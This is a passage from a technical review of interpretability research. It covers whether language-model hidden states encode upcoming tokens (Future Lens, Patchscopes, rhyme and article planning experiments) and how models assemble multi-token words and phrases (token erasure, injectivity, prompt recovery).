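The learned prompt recovers the second token best from layer 14, halfway through GPT-J, and less well from later layers. Pal and colleagues infer that the middle layers encode information about later tokens. In the interview, Bau suggested that the late layers erase some of this information and use the space for something else.

The method itself would produce a decline in the late layers, whatever the states contain. After the researchers move h into the prompt, GPT-J predicts "York" at the position of "New", and information from h can reach that position only through attention. If they insert h after layer 14, fourteen layers remain in which attention can carry that information. After layer 25 three remain, and after layer 28 none do, so h can then affect only the prediction of "New".

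In the Marty McFly example, the first token is correct in the last-layer readings at "Mart", "y" and "Mc" ("y", "Mc" and "Fly"), but the tokens after it are generic, such as a line break and "The", or "and I'm". These later tokens come from the learned prompt and the first token alone. Layer 28 could therefore serve as the control the study lacks, because accuracy there at offset 2 shows how well the learned prompt predicts without information from h.

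The linear maps don't depend on the remaining layers, so we can use them to check whether the information disappears. Both maps averaged about 25% at layer 14 and did better at some other layer. The interviewer looked at the published curves and described those for the linear maps as roughly flat with a slight rise. The information these maps can read about the second token therefore does not seem to disappear in the late layers.

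Moving a state into a late layer also leaves the prompt's original states in the layers below it. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) point out that later tokens can still attend to these original states, and they suspect that this interferes when a model has to write several tokens about the inserted state. In *Future Lens*, for example, "New" would attend to the original state at the end of the prompt in layers 1 to 14, and to h only above them. A better test would move h from a late layer into an early one, where most of GPT-J's layers could still use it.

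### Making a model describe a hidden state

Patchscopes is a general method for this kind of experiment. The researcher takes a hidden state from any layer and position in one prompt, transforms it if necessary, and inserts it at any layer and position in another prompt, in the same model or a different one. *Future Lens* is the special case in which the model and the layer stay the same.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a prompt that reads the next token from a hidden state without any training. It consists of examples of repeated tokens ("tok → tok"), followed by a slot for the hidden state. In GPT-J and three other models, it recovered the next token from layer 10 upwards more accurately than either the logit lens or the tuned lens. The weak results of Pal's fixed prompts may therefore be partly due to their wording, although Ghandeharioun and colleagues used their prompt only for offset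 1.

Their other experiments produced longer text. In one, they took the state at the last token of a name, such as "States" in a sentence that mentions the United States, and inserted it into GPT-J at the end of a prompt like "The largest city in". They then checked whether the answer, here "New York City", appeared in the next 20 tokens. This method recovered a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a linear probe, and a country's currency 51.0% of the time, compared with 17.7%. The scoring was generous because one success at any target layer counted. Half of the 12 tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe.

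The sentences came from Wikipedia and mentioned the United States for many different reasons, so GPT-J was generally not about to write "New York City". It produced those three tokens because the new prompt called for a city and the model's weights contain the answer. The hidden state only had to supply the country. Some of the phrases that *Future Lens* recovers could arise in the same way, from a state that identifies an arena or a film character.

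Moving the state prevents anything else in the original prompt from reaching the output, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers that run afterwards can add information. The output therefore shows what a model can work out from the state, which may be more than the state contains.

One experiment gave Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, a prompt with three names and a short description of each. The model then had to describe the hidden state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". From layers 1 and 2, it described a country in the United Kingdom. From layer 4, it described a title held by queens, and from layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. From layer 6, it wrote a sentence with Diana's full name, the years of her birth and death, and a mention of her marriage and humanitarian work. Most of this sentence was neither in the prompt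 nor about to follow it. Probably the state identifies Diana by layer 6 and the model supplies the rest from memory.

If this explanation is right, the output should depend on the model that does the describing, and it does. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues had Vicuna 13B describe states from the smaller Vicuna 7B, its descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than those Vicuna 7B gave of the same states. In the Pythia family, the smaller model gave the better descriptions, so a larger model is not always better at this task.

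They also compared the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. The descriptions of the rare subjects matched Wikipedia much less well. This could be because the states of rare names identify their subjects less clearly, or because the model knows too little about them to write a good description, and the comparison doesn't show which. A failed reading is therefore weak evidence that a state is empty, particularly when the phrase is rare.

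### Why the results do not measure recall

Pal's project began with memorized licences, but the published study did not separate memorized from unmemorized passages in its test text. The 48.4% rate therefore applies to predictable text in general, and the rate for memorized phrases could be higher or lower.

Researchers could measure recall by applying the same readers to extractable sequences and to comparable passages that GPT-J has never seen. They would have to match the two sets for GPT-J's confidence. In *Future Lens*, accuracy at offset 2 rose from 26% to 95% as GPT-J's confidence increased, and Chen and colleagues found that models give memorized tokens much higher probabilities than other tokens. Without matching, the memorized passages would probably score higher even if their hidden states encoded no more of the coming phrase.

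The idioms of Haviv and colleagues would also help with the problem of supplied tokens. If h is taken from the last token of "crying over", "spilt" is supplied, and the learned prompt produces "milk", then h must have contributed something, because "over spilt" doesn't point to "milk" on its own. But h could have contributed either "milk" itself or only "crying", from which GPT-J would complete the idiom as it normally does. The linear maps get neither "spilt" nor the use of GPT-J's later layers, so if a map trained on other text predicted "milk" from h, that would be better evidence that the state already held the end of the phrase.

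## How far ahead does the information reach, and does the model use it?

Pal and colleagues stopped at offset 4, and their most accurate reader was given the correct earlier tokens. Ma and Rui tested longer offsets with linear probes, which get only the hidden state. They had Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B continue 1,200 samples from the Pile by greedy decoding, and trained a separate probe for each layer and offset. They counted a prediction as correct if the probe's top five tokens included the one the model went on to write. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at offset 8 the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that uses only token frequency.

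The probes had little training data for their size. For Llama-3.1-70B, each one has more than a billion weights but learned from roughly 100,000 examples, drawn from 1,000 training samples. A better probe might find something at offset 8 that these missed. But these probes beat the baseline at shorter offsets with the same amount of data, so they would probably have detected a strong signal at offset 8.

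### Exact tokens and topics

A hidden state can encode the topic of the coming text without encoding its words, and top-five accuracy barely measures this. Suppose a state from a text on Mayan architecture raises the probability of "temple" eight tokens later from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 200. Even after this 250-fold increase, "the", "of" and the comma are more likely. A probe that detected the topic perfectly would therefore make the same top five guesses as the baseline.

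Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, took the states at the blank line between two paragraphs written by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tried to recover the second paragraph from them. Unlike Pal and colleagues, they used states from many layers at once, so their results are not about a single vector. In one method, they moved the states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write up to 128 tokens. In the other, they trained a linear map from the states to the input of a separate text decoder, which then wrote the paragraph.

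As a baseline, the model continued from an empty prompt plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph. On a similarity scale where unrelated text scored 0.20 and a rewrite from the full context scored 0.82, moving the states scored 0.43, the linear map scored 0.55, and the baseline with five real tokens scored 0.50. The states at the blank line were therefore about as useful to the model as the paragraph's first five tokens.

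The methods mostly recovered the subject of the original paragraph. A language model judged 76% of the paragraphs from the linear map to be in at least a related domain, compared with 51% when the generating model had seen ten real tokens. But only 3% shared a moderate amount of detail with the original. Moving the states instead produced that much detail in 15% of paragraphs, slightly below the 17% for five real tokens.

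The topic may also come from the prompt. In one test, Pochinkov and colleagues asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. A state that encodes this request reveals the next topic, even if it encodes none of the wording. In Gemma-2-9B, text generated from states just before the blank line between the paragraphs had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph over 20 pairs of topics, and the similarity rose to 0.48 at the blank line. This suggests that the model retrieves the next topic from the prompt at about the point where it needs it.

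Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied the reasoning that models write out before answering a question. For each layer, they trained a small nonlinear network to predict each of the next eight tokens from one hidden state. They mainly tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that they had trained on the study's 12 tasks. Top-five accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then declined, particularly on knowledge questions. Accuracy was much lower with Qwen3-32B, which they had not trained on those tasks.

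Accuracy held up at longer offsets only in tasks whose solutions follow a fixed format, such as deciding whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The model goes through the list in the same format each time, so a reader that has learned the format can predict much of the text. But a probe for the final answer stayed at chance (51%) until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97%.

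A memorized licence also has fixed wording, so a reader trained on licences might predict the token at offset 8 well because the state encodes which licence this is and the current position in it. The reader could then supply the next eight tokens from its training, even if the state did not contain them. The learned prompt in *Future Lens* has a similar problem, since some of the phrase could come from the reader.

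At offset 2, the amount of information seems to depend on whether the model needs it. The choice between "a" and "an" is a useful test because it depends on the sound of the next word. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, applied the hidden-state map from *Future Lens* at places where three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters were about to write an article. In the late layers, the map's top five predictions included the word after the article about 90% of the time. The map did much worse at randomly chosen places in the same kind of text. Kim and Lee kept only places where the model predicted both the article and the next word correctly, so the 90% is not a rate for English in general. The difference between the two groups is more informative than the rate itself, because the random places went through the same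 filter.

### Why would a state encode later tokens?

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) offers two explanations for why a hidden state encodes information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that does not help with the next token because later positions will need it. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too. If the state at "in" encodes that the arena is in New York, that information would be a breadcrumb, because it helps the model predict both "New" and "York". Working out "City" at the same position would be pre-caching, provided it made no difference to the prediction of "New".

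Training can produce either, because later positions attend to earlier states. Let Lₛ be the error in predicting the token after position s, and let θₜ stand for the model's weights as it uses them at position t. The weights are the same at every position, but one can calculate the effect of each use separately. Ordinary training adjusts them according to

Σₜ ∂Lₜ/∂θₜ + Σₜ<ₛ ∂Lₛ/∂θₜ

Pre-caching depends on the terms with t < s, which reward a computation for reducing errors at later positions. Wu and colleagues trained models without these terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier states, but training has not shaped those states for later use. If it performs as well as an ordinary model, pre-caching can't have contributed much.

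Ordinary training produced pre-caching in a synthetic task designed to reward it. But on natural language, according to *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary on the forum LessWrong, GPT-2 performed about equally well with both kinds of training, while in the Pythia family the advantage of ordinary training grew with model size. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs are the better explanation for natural language, especially in small models, and that pre-caching matters more as models get larger.

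*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested the two explanations on Gemma 2. The researchers gave each of the model's internal features a pre-caching score, then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, the maps relied less on features with high pre-caching scores, which the paper calls strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result suggests that probes like those in *Future Lens* mostly pick up by-products of predicting the next token. However, a negative correlation doesn't rule out some contribution from pre-caching, and a feature could be useful to later positions without predicting a particular token.

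Looking further ahead is more useful in some tasks. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on an artificial grammar and on finding a path between two points in a graph. They measured the mutual information between a model's computation on the prompt and its final-layer state at each token it then wrote. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the grammar task, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value over ten tokens. In the path task, it stayed high, and for short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

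They also found that the prompt's states encoded correct paths that the model did not go on to write. For short paths, the mutual information with the unused correct path was more than seven times that with an unconnected decoy. Researchers can therefore recover a continuation from a model's states that the model is not about to write. However, these measurements cover all positions in the prompt. The researchers also use them only for comparisons, since mutual information can't show whether the model uses the information its states share.

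Breadcrumbs and pre-caching are explanations of why training puts the information there. Under either one, a later position might not use the information in a particular piece of text. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, and most interventions so far have involved rhyme.

### Rhymes at the line break

Ma and Rui's rhyming couplets gave a different result from ordinary text. After a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break, a distance at which the probes on ordinary text had found nothing. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme much more accurately than one at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme.

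In Gemma-3, the advantage of the line break grew with model size, from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Ma and Rui point out that information about the rhyme could be present at the line break simply because the model attends from there to "fright", even if no later computation uses it.

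Their patching experiment, described earlier, tested this. In Gemma-3-27B, it redirected 63% of the rhymes at layer 33 of 62, where the intervention worked best (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The experiment used five pairs of first lines, such as a pair ending in "fright" and "fear", and sampled 20 second lines for each pair. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. In every other model, replacing the line break's states at all layers at once changed at most 7% of the rhymes.

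In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the state at "fright" redirects the rhyme at every layer, so these models keep taking the rhyme from that word. In Gemma-3-27B, this works in the early layers but largely stops working around layer 30, where replacing the state at the line break begins to have an effect. This is good evidence that Gemma normally uses the line break, because if it still took the rhyme from "fright" in the later layers, replacing the state there should still redirect it.

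Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads. Each layer has many heads, and each head copies information from earlier positions according to its own weights. At the line break, three heads in layers 28 and 30 put at least 95% of their weight on the rhyme word. To isolate this route, they first replaced only the state at "fright" and recorded what the heads then copied to the line break. They then inserted only these outputs into a run on the original couplet. When they did this with the five heads that attend most strongly to the rhyme word, 57% of the second lines took the new rhyme, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state.

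A simpler version of the experiment took the heads' outputs directly from the other couplet. Using one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but with five the rate was 46%. Several heads therefore seem to carry the rhyme together, so testing them one at a time would have missed the effect. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the feed-forward networks. The 90% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of first lines, and other rhymes may depend on other heads.

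Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a broader conclusion in *What's the plan?*, where they call implicit planning universal. They changed the rhyme in many models by adding a vector at the end of the first line, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. The disagreement is partly about which position to test. Ma and Rui describe that work as finding that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters keep the information at the last word of the first line. Changing the state at "fright" alters the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, so a change in the rhyme is unsurprising. Changing the state at the line break tests whether the model has passed the rhyme information to that position. When Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with added vectors, only Gemma-3-27B of the three largest models responded to changes there.

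### Planning by a stricter definition

A state that determines a later word may have no influence on the words in between. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). A probe can't establish either condition. In their example, a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and a probe could predict many of the coming tokens even though the task needs no planning.

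Forward planning alone would also be too weak. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would still write "is" next, so "Austin" played no part in choosing "is". By contrast, the article after "Someone who handles financial records is" should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant".

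Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was correct, doing so in more than 80% of cases. To find out why, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that split a layer's feed-forward computation into many features, few of which are active at once. At the word "is", they found features for "accountant" and for similar words in the other sentences.

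Switching these features off made models choose "an" less often. Multiplying them by five corrected many of the wrong answers, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because models choose "a" by default. Boosting randomly selected features did not help.

The "accountant" feature might simply raise the score of "an" directly, since the two often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by boosting the feature while keeping all others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of it passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one unit of several tokens, in which case it would not need to plan. They respond that models also choose between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored unit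 is less plausible. But the objection applies directly to memorized phrases, since a model that has stored "New York City" as a unit could represent the whole phrase at "in" without planning.

Kim and Lee also intervened on the model's choice between "a" and "an". They found a direction in the models' token vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest, including nearly all exceptions such as "hour" and "university". They used their *Future Lens* map to translate this direction to the position before the article, then shifted the hidden state there along it. At the most effective layers, this flipped 84% to 90% of the articles. They conclude that the model predicts the word after the article and chooses the article to match that word's sound.

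Their experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. The late layers already encode the article, and a map trained on this data could learn that words beginning with a vowel sound follow "an". The direction it yields would then partly be the direction for "an" itself, and shifting the state along it would change the article without involving any forecast. The 90% accuracy in naming the word after the article is harder to explain this way, because thousands of words can follow "an". So the state probably contains the forecast, but the changes in the article are weaker evidence that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen's test with frozen features is more convincing on this point.

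Over longer distances, backward planning mostly disappears. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets and then altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line. In the larger models, up to about 40% of the second lines used the new rhyme, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The wording before the rhyme changed too, but it did not suit the new rhyme any better. When given the second lines without their last word, the altered model produced the new rhyme as often after the old wording as after the new.

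These models bring the rhyme forward only as the second line nears its end, when features that mark the approaching end cause them to attend back to the end of the first line. If Qwen3-32B works the same way, that would explain why Ma and Rui could read the rhyme at its line break but could not change it there.

In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific word shortly before it was due, such as "night" just before "in the night". These features are closer to phrase recall than the rhyme features are. When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in the middle of simple stories, the model often used the word, sometimes with a suitable phrase around it, but the effect depended heavily on how strongly they activated the features.

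In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) also require that a feature for a later token influence the tokens before it. They compared Gemma-2-2B with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which researchers at Anthropic had studied with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. It normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed its "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Gemma-2-2B also wrote a rhyming line ("A tasty treat, a crunchy habit"), but its features for "habit" had no effect until the last step, which Nainani and colleagues call improvisation.

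They found both behaviours when the same model wrote short programs. In one case, it had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which requires the index 1 near the end of the line. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that precedes this instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the "1" never appeared. This fits their definition of planning, but it may be too easy to satisfy. Any intervention that leads the model to write a different, sensible program will change the next token and may remove the later token, whether or not the feature represented a plan.

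### Training on several tokens at once

Ordinary training scores the model only on the next token, so researchers have tried scoring it on several. In *Future Token Prediction*, Walker (2024) trained a 12-layer model so that a small decoder could predict the next eight tokens from the final state at each position. Readers trained on these states predicted tokens at offsets 2 to 5 considerably better than readers trained on the final states of an ordinary model. States at neighbouring positions were also more alike, as one would expect if each encodes a stretch of text instead of one token. But Walker tested only the final layer. The ordinary model may have had more of this information in earlier layers, since the learned prompt in *Future Lens* worked best on states from the middle layers.

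Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used a different design, in which separate output layers predict the next few tokens from shared states. They found no consistent difference from ordinary training in how far ahead the computation reached. On long paths, the models trained to predict several tokens solved 85% of the problems, compared with 60% for ordinarily trained models, but they did slightly worse on short paths. The two studies measured different things: one examined single final-layer vectors, and the other examined all the states in the prompt. Forcing the next eight tokens through one vector seems to change what that vector contains. It is less clear whether it also changes what the model as a whole computes in advance, and both studies used models far smaller than those in current use.

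### From rhymes to memorized phrases

A rhyme is a constraint that the model works out from the prompt. "Fright" allows "night", "light" and many other endings, each of which could complete many different lines. A state can therefore encode the rhyme of a word eight tokens away without encoding any of the seven tokens in between. The 63% result in Gemma-3-27B is evidence that the model can pass on a sound in this way, but not that a state can hold the wording of a line. The probes on ordinary text suggest that states usually don't hold the wording of what follows.

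A memorized phrase has only one correct wording, and the model has stored the associations between its words. Each token the model writes helps it retrieve the next, which reduces the need to carry the phrase in a state. In a couplet, the words between the two rhyming words need not indicate the second one, so the model has to get it from somewhere else. The model might rely on information about tokens far ahead for rhymes but not for memorized phrases.

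Tests for backward planning are also poorly suited to memorized phrases. Suppose that the state at "in" encodes all of "New York City". Suppressing "City" there would not change the next token, since "New" is right either way. By the criteria of Hanna and Ameisen or Nainani and colleagues, this would not count as planning, even though the state encoded the whole phrase. The model would probably also still produce "City" later, because "New York" is enough to predict it. A negative result would therefore show only that the model can do without the information.

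The importance of position and layer does carry over. Patching only the line break would wrongly suggest that Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the rhyme word, and patching only the rhyme word after layer 30 would wrongly suggest the same about Gemma-3-27B. Both models use it, but by different routes. The route may also differ between models of the same family. When Ma and Rui replaced the line break at all layers, they redirected two thirds of the rhymes in Gemma-3-27B and none in Gemma-3-12B. Results from GPT-J may therefore not hold for larger or newer models.

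## What does a hidden state keep of a phrase already read?

The same questions arise about text the model has just read as about the rhymes and articles it has yet to write. Once "New York City" is in the prompt, the state at "City" can draw on all three tokens. The model may combine them into one representation of the city, which would make the phrase a unit. Most of the evidence comes from words the tokenizer splits and from names.

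### How models assemble a word from its pieces

A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which mean little on their own. No state before "appiness" can reflect the complete word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found that models assemble such words at the last piece. They compared split words with nonsense words made by shuffling the pieces. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, a simple classifier told the two apart 89% of the time from the state at the last piece but only 61% of the time from the state at the second-to-last piece, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

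Kaplan and colleagues then used Patchscopes to insert the hidden state at a word's last piece into the prompt "Repeat this word twice", in place of an ordinary input token. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote the whole word 64% of the time. It could repeat 77.4% of the words using the state from at least one layer. So for most split words, a single hidden state is enough to make the model produce several tokens, at least when the prompt asks for repetition.

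The word's meaning appears at about the same depth. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compares two models' vectors with people's ratings of how related pairs of words are. For split words, the input vectors hardly predict the ratings (rank correlations of 0.15 and 0.06). After five or six layers, the states at the last piece predict them much better (0.59 and 0.51), almost as well as input vectors do for single-token words (0.63 and 0.62).

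To find out which components do this, Busigin and Pinter (*Inside the LLM Word Factory*, 2026) split words that normally have their own token and compared the result with the intact word. In Llama-2-7B, "po" and "or" combine well into "poor", but "err" and "or" combine badly into "error". They took the attention output at "or" in the model's second layer from the "poor" run and inserted it into the "error" run. This closed 53% of the gap between the runs in how closely the final state resembled "poor". For pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", moving the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but moving the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. This happened within roughly the first third of the layers in all twelve models they tested.

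Kaplan and colleagues think that the feed-forward networks look the word up in an internal lexicon, because for 85% of words a feed-forward layer adds a representation of the word before the word becomes readable in the hidden state. Busigin and Pinter disagree that this is a lookup, because the quality of the assembled word changed smoothly when they scaled the feed-forward output up or down. But scaling the result of a lookup could also have a smooth effect, since a retrieved vector scaled to half its length still points towards the right word. Gradually changing the network's input would be a better test.

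### Token erasure

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that the state at a word's last piece does not encode the word's pieces, even if it represents the whole word. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to recover the token at a state's own position (offset 0), the three before it (offsets −1 to −3) and the next one. Each layer and offset had its own probe, trained on 428,000 tokens from the Pile.

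Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on factual statements that the models complete correctly, including 5,063 for Llama-2-7B. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "the movie Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both the current token and the preceding ones fell sharply in the early layers, a loss they place at around layer 10. Accuracy did not drop this way at the other tokens in the statements. It did drop at the last tokens of names and of words split into several tokens in Wikipedia articles, and Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern.

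Feucht and colleagues interpret this erasure as a sign that the model is combining tokens into a unit. The tokenizer splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", and neither piece helps convey the word's meaning. Once the model has a representation of the word, the pieces are of little use and it can overwrite them. The timing fits this interpretation, since Kaplan and colleagues recovered whole words best from layers 5 to 7.

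When a name is a single token, the preceding token isn't part of it, and the probes recovered that preceding token almost 100% of the time. This suggests that the loss has to do with combining tokens, not with names as such. However, on ordinary text from the Pile, the probes' accuracy on current and preceding tokens also fell, though more gradually. Erasure is therefore a faster version of something that happens to most tokens, and a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that tokens form a unit.

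### Reading out a vocabulary

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of tokens. Let δ(t, i) be the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token at offset i. For a sequence of n tokens that ends at position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ±δ(t, i)] / (2n + 1)

The sum covers every position t in the sequence and the offsets −1 and −2. The sign is plus if the token at that offset belongs to the sequence and minus if it comes before the sequence. For "Star Wars" in "the movie Star Wars", writing δ(Wars, Star) for the fall at "Wars" in the probability of "Star", this gives

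ψ = [δ(Wars, Wars) + δ(Wars, Star) − δ(Wars, movie) − δ(Star, movie) − δ(Star, the)] / 5

The score is high if the probe at "Wars" loses "Star" and "Wars" while the probes at both tokens keep "the" and "movie". (Feucht and colleagues do not report a score for this phrase.)

An algorithm then divides a document into non-overlapping segments, choosing the highest-scoring sequences first. In a paragraph about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the top segments for Llama-2-7B were "dramatic" (0.582), "twists" (0.555) and "low bass" (0.415), while ", and fast whole" scored 0.016. To estimate a model's implicit vocabulary, the researchers segmented 500 documents and listed the multi-token sequences that appeared more than once. For Llama-2-7B, the Wikipedia list has about 1,800 entries. The highest-scoring include "North Dakota", "Czech Republic" and "Mediterranean", but also "enn State" and "began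 operations".

They compared these lists with all the split words and multi-token names in the documents. Precision is the share of listed sequences that are split words (or names), and recall is the share of split words (or names) that appear in the lists.

| Model | Text | Precision, words (%) | Recall, words (%) | Precision, names (%) | Recall, names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wikipedia | 30.6 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 |
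| Llama-2-7B | Pile | 29.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wikipedia | 4.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Pile | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Precision may be low partly because the comparison covers only words and names, while a model may also have units for other expressions. Llama-3-8B's tokenizer has four times as many tokens, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its units are therefore longer, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". But the same list contains fragments like "an unincorpor". Nobody has a list of the model's real units, so, as they acknowledge, there is no way to tell whether an odd entry is one of them or an error.

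Even a perfect score would have limited recall, because the lists leave out anything that appears only once. Still, 1.6% recall is far below the 77.4% of split words that Llama-2-7B could repeat from a single state in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different words, but the score probably misses many units that the model forms.

A high score can also depend heavily on what the states retain about the surrounding text, not just on erasure. In a two-token sequence, only two of the five terms measure forgetting within the sequence, so they can contribute at most 2/5 = 0.4. The two-token sequence "storm" scored 0.716. If the researchers computed the score as the formula states, the rest must come from tokens before "storm" that became easier to recover in the deeper layer.

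### Is the information really gone?

The fall in accuracy shows that the probes can no longer recover the tokens. The state may have lost the information, or it may encode it in a form that a linear map can't pick up. Probes trained on all kinds of text may also be poorly suited to the last tokens of names. Feucht and colleagues checked the training data and found that names were about as frequent as other sequences. If the probes were simply bad at names, accuracy should also have dropped sharply on the first and middle tokens of names, but it didn't. Training new probes only on the last tokens of names and words would test this explanation more directly.

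If a hidden state represents a word as a unit, it still carries information about the word's tokens. Llama-2-7B always splits a given spelling of "northeastern" the same way ("n", "ort", "he" and "astern"), so a state that identifies the word also determines its tokens. When the model repeats a multi-token word from one state, it writes those same tokens. A linear probe would have to learn the tokens of each word separately, and 428,000 training tokens are far too few for that. What Feucht and colleagues call erasure may therefore be a change of format. In the early layers, one linear map can recover any preceding token, but in later layers, recovering it requires knowing how the word is split.

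A mathematical result from 2025 goes further. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, with probability one, no two different prompts give a model exactly the same state at their last token. For two prompts s and s′, they consider the squared distance between these states as a function of the model's weights θ:

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

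The operations in these models are smooth enough that d is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that random weights almost never fall in it. The second case holds, because some weights make d nonzero by having attention copy the token where the prompts differ. Gradient descent doesn't move the weights into that set either.

Experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model or layer they tested. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.62, far above the 0.000001 threshold for counting them as equal. They also took ten prompts with especially similar states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no matches. These tests cover prompts from different texts and prompts that differ in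 their last token, but pairs that differ only in one token far from the end would be a harder test.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. This is mathematically correct, but the theorem doesn't establish how large the differences between states are. If a state encoded "Star" only through a change in the sixth decimal place, the states for different prompts would still be distinct, but a probe might not detect the difference and later layers might not respond to it. The theorem also applies to exact real numbers, whereas computers store states with limited precision, so for long enough prompts some states would have to coincide. Distinct states therefore don't guarantee that the preceding tokens can be decoded in practice, and they are not evidence that the model uses them.

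In recovery experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the states of GPT-2 Small without error, including ten random sequences of tokens. They did the same for 50 prompts of ten tokens with compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, they used the states at every position, along with the model's weights. In "Star Wars", for example, they could recover "Star" from the state at "Star" and needed the state at "Wars" only to recover "Wars". Their success suggests that a state still determines its own token, even where a linear probe might fail, but it doesn't test what the state keeps of earlier tokens. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough in principle to recover the whole prompt, but they leave an efficient method for that to future work.

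Other recovery studies also use many hidden states. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from the states for the whole prompt, with medical dialogues among the test cases. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from one state per token. Neither result shows that thousands of tokens can be recovered from a single vector.

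### When do phrases become units?

A model has to combine the pieces of a split word into a unit to make sense of it. A phrase such as "pick up" consists of ordinary words, so the model could either build its meaning from them or store the phrase whole. Linguists have long debated which of the two people do, and some argue that whether people store a phrase depends on how common it is. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) tested this idea on models.

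They trained a classifier to recognize the hidden state of "up" as a preposition, then applied it to "up" in thousands of verb phrases. If a phrase is a unit, its "up" should look less like the ordinary word. They estimated the effects of the phrase's frequency in training text and of its predictability, which is high if "up" usually follows the verb. If a verb occurs c times and "up" follows it k times, predictability is

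log(k / (c − k))

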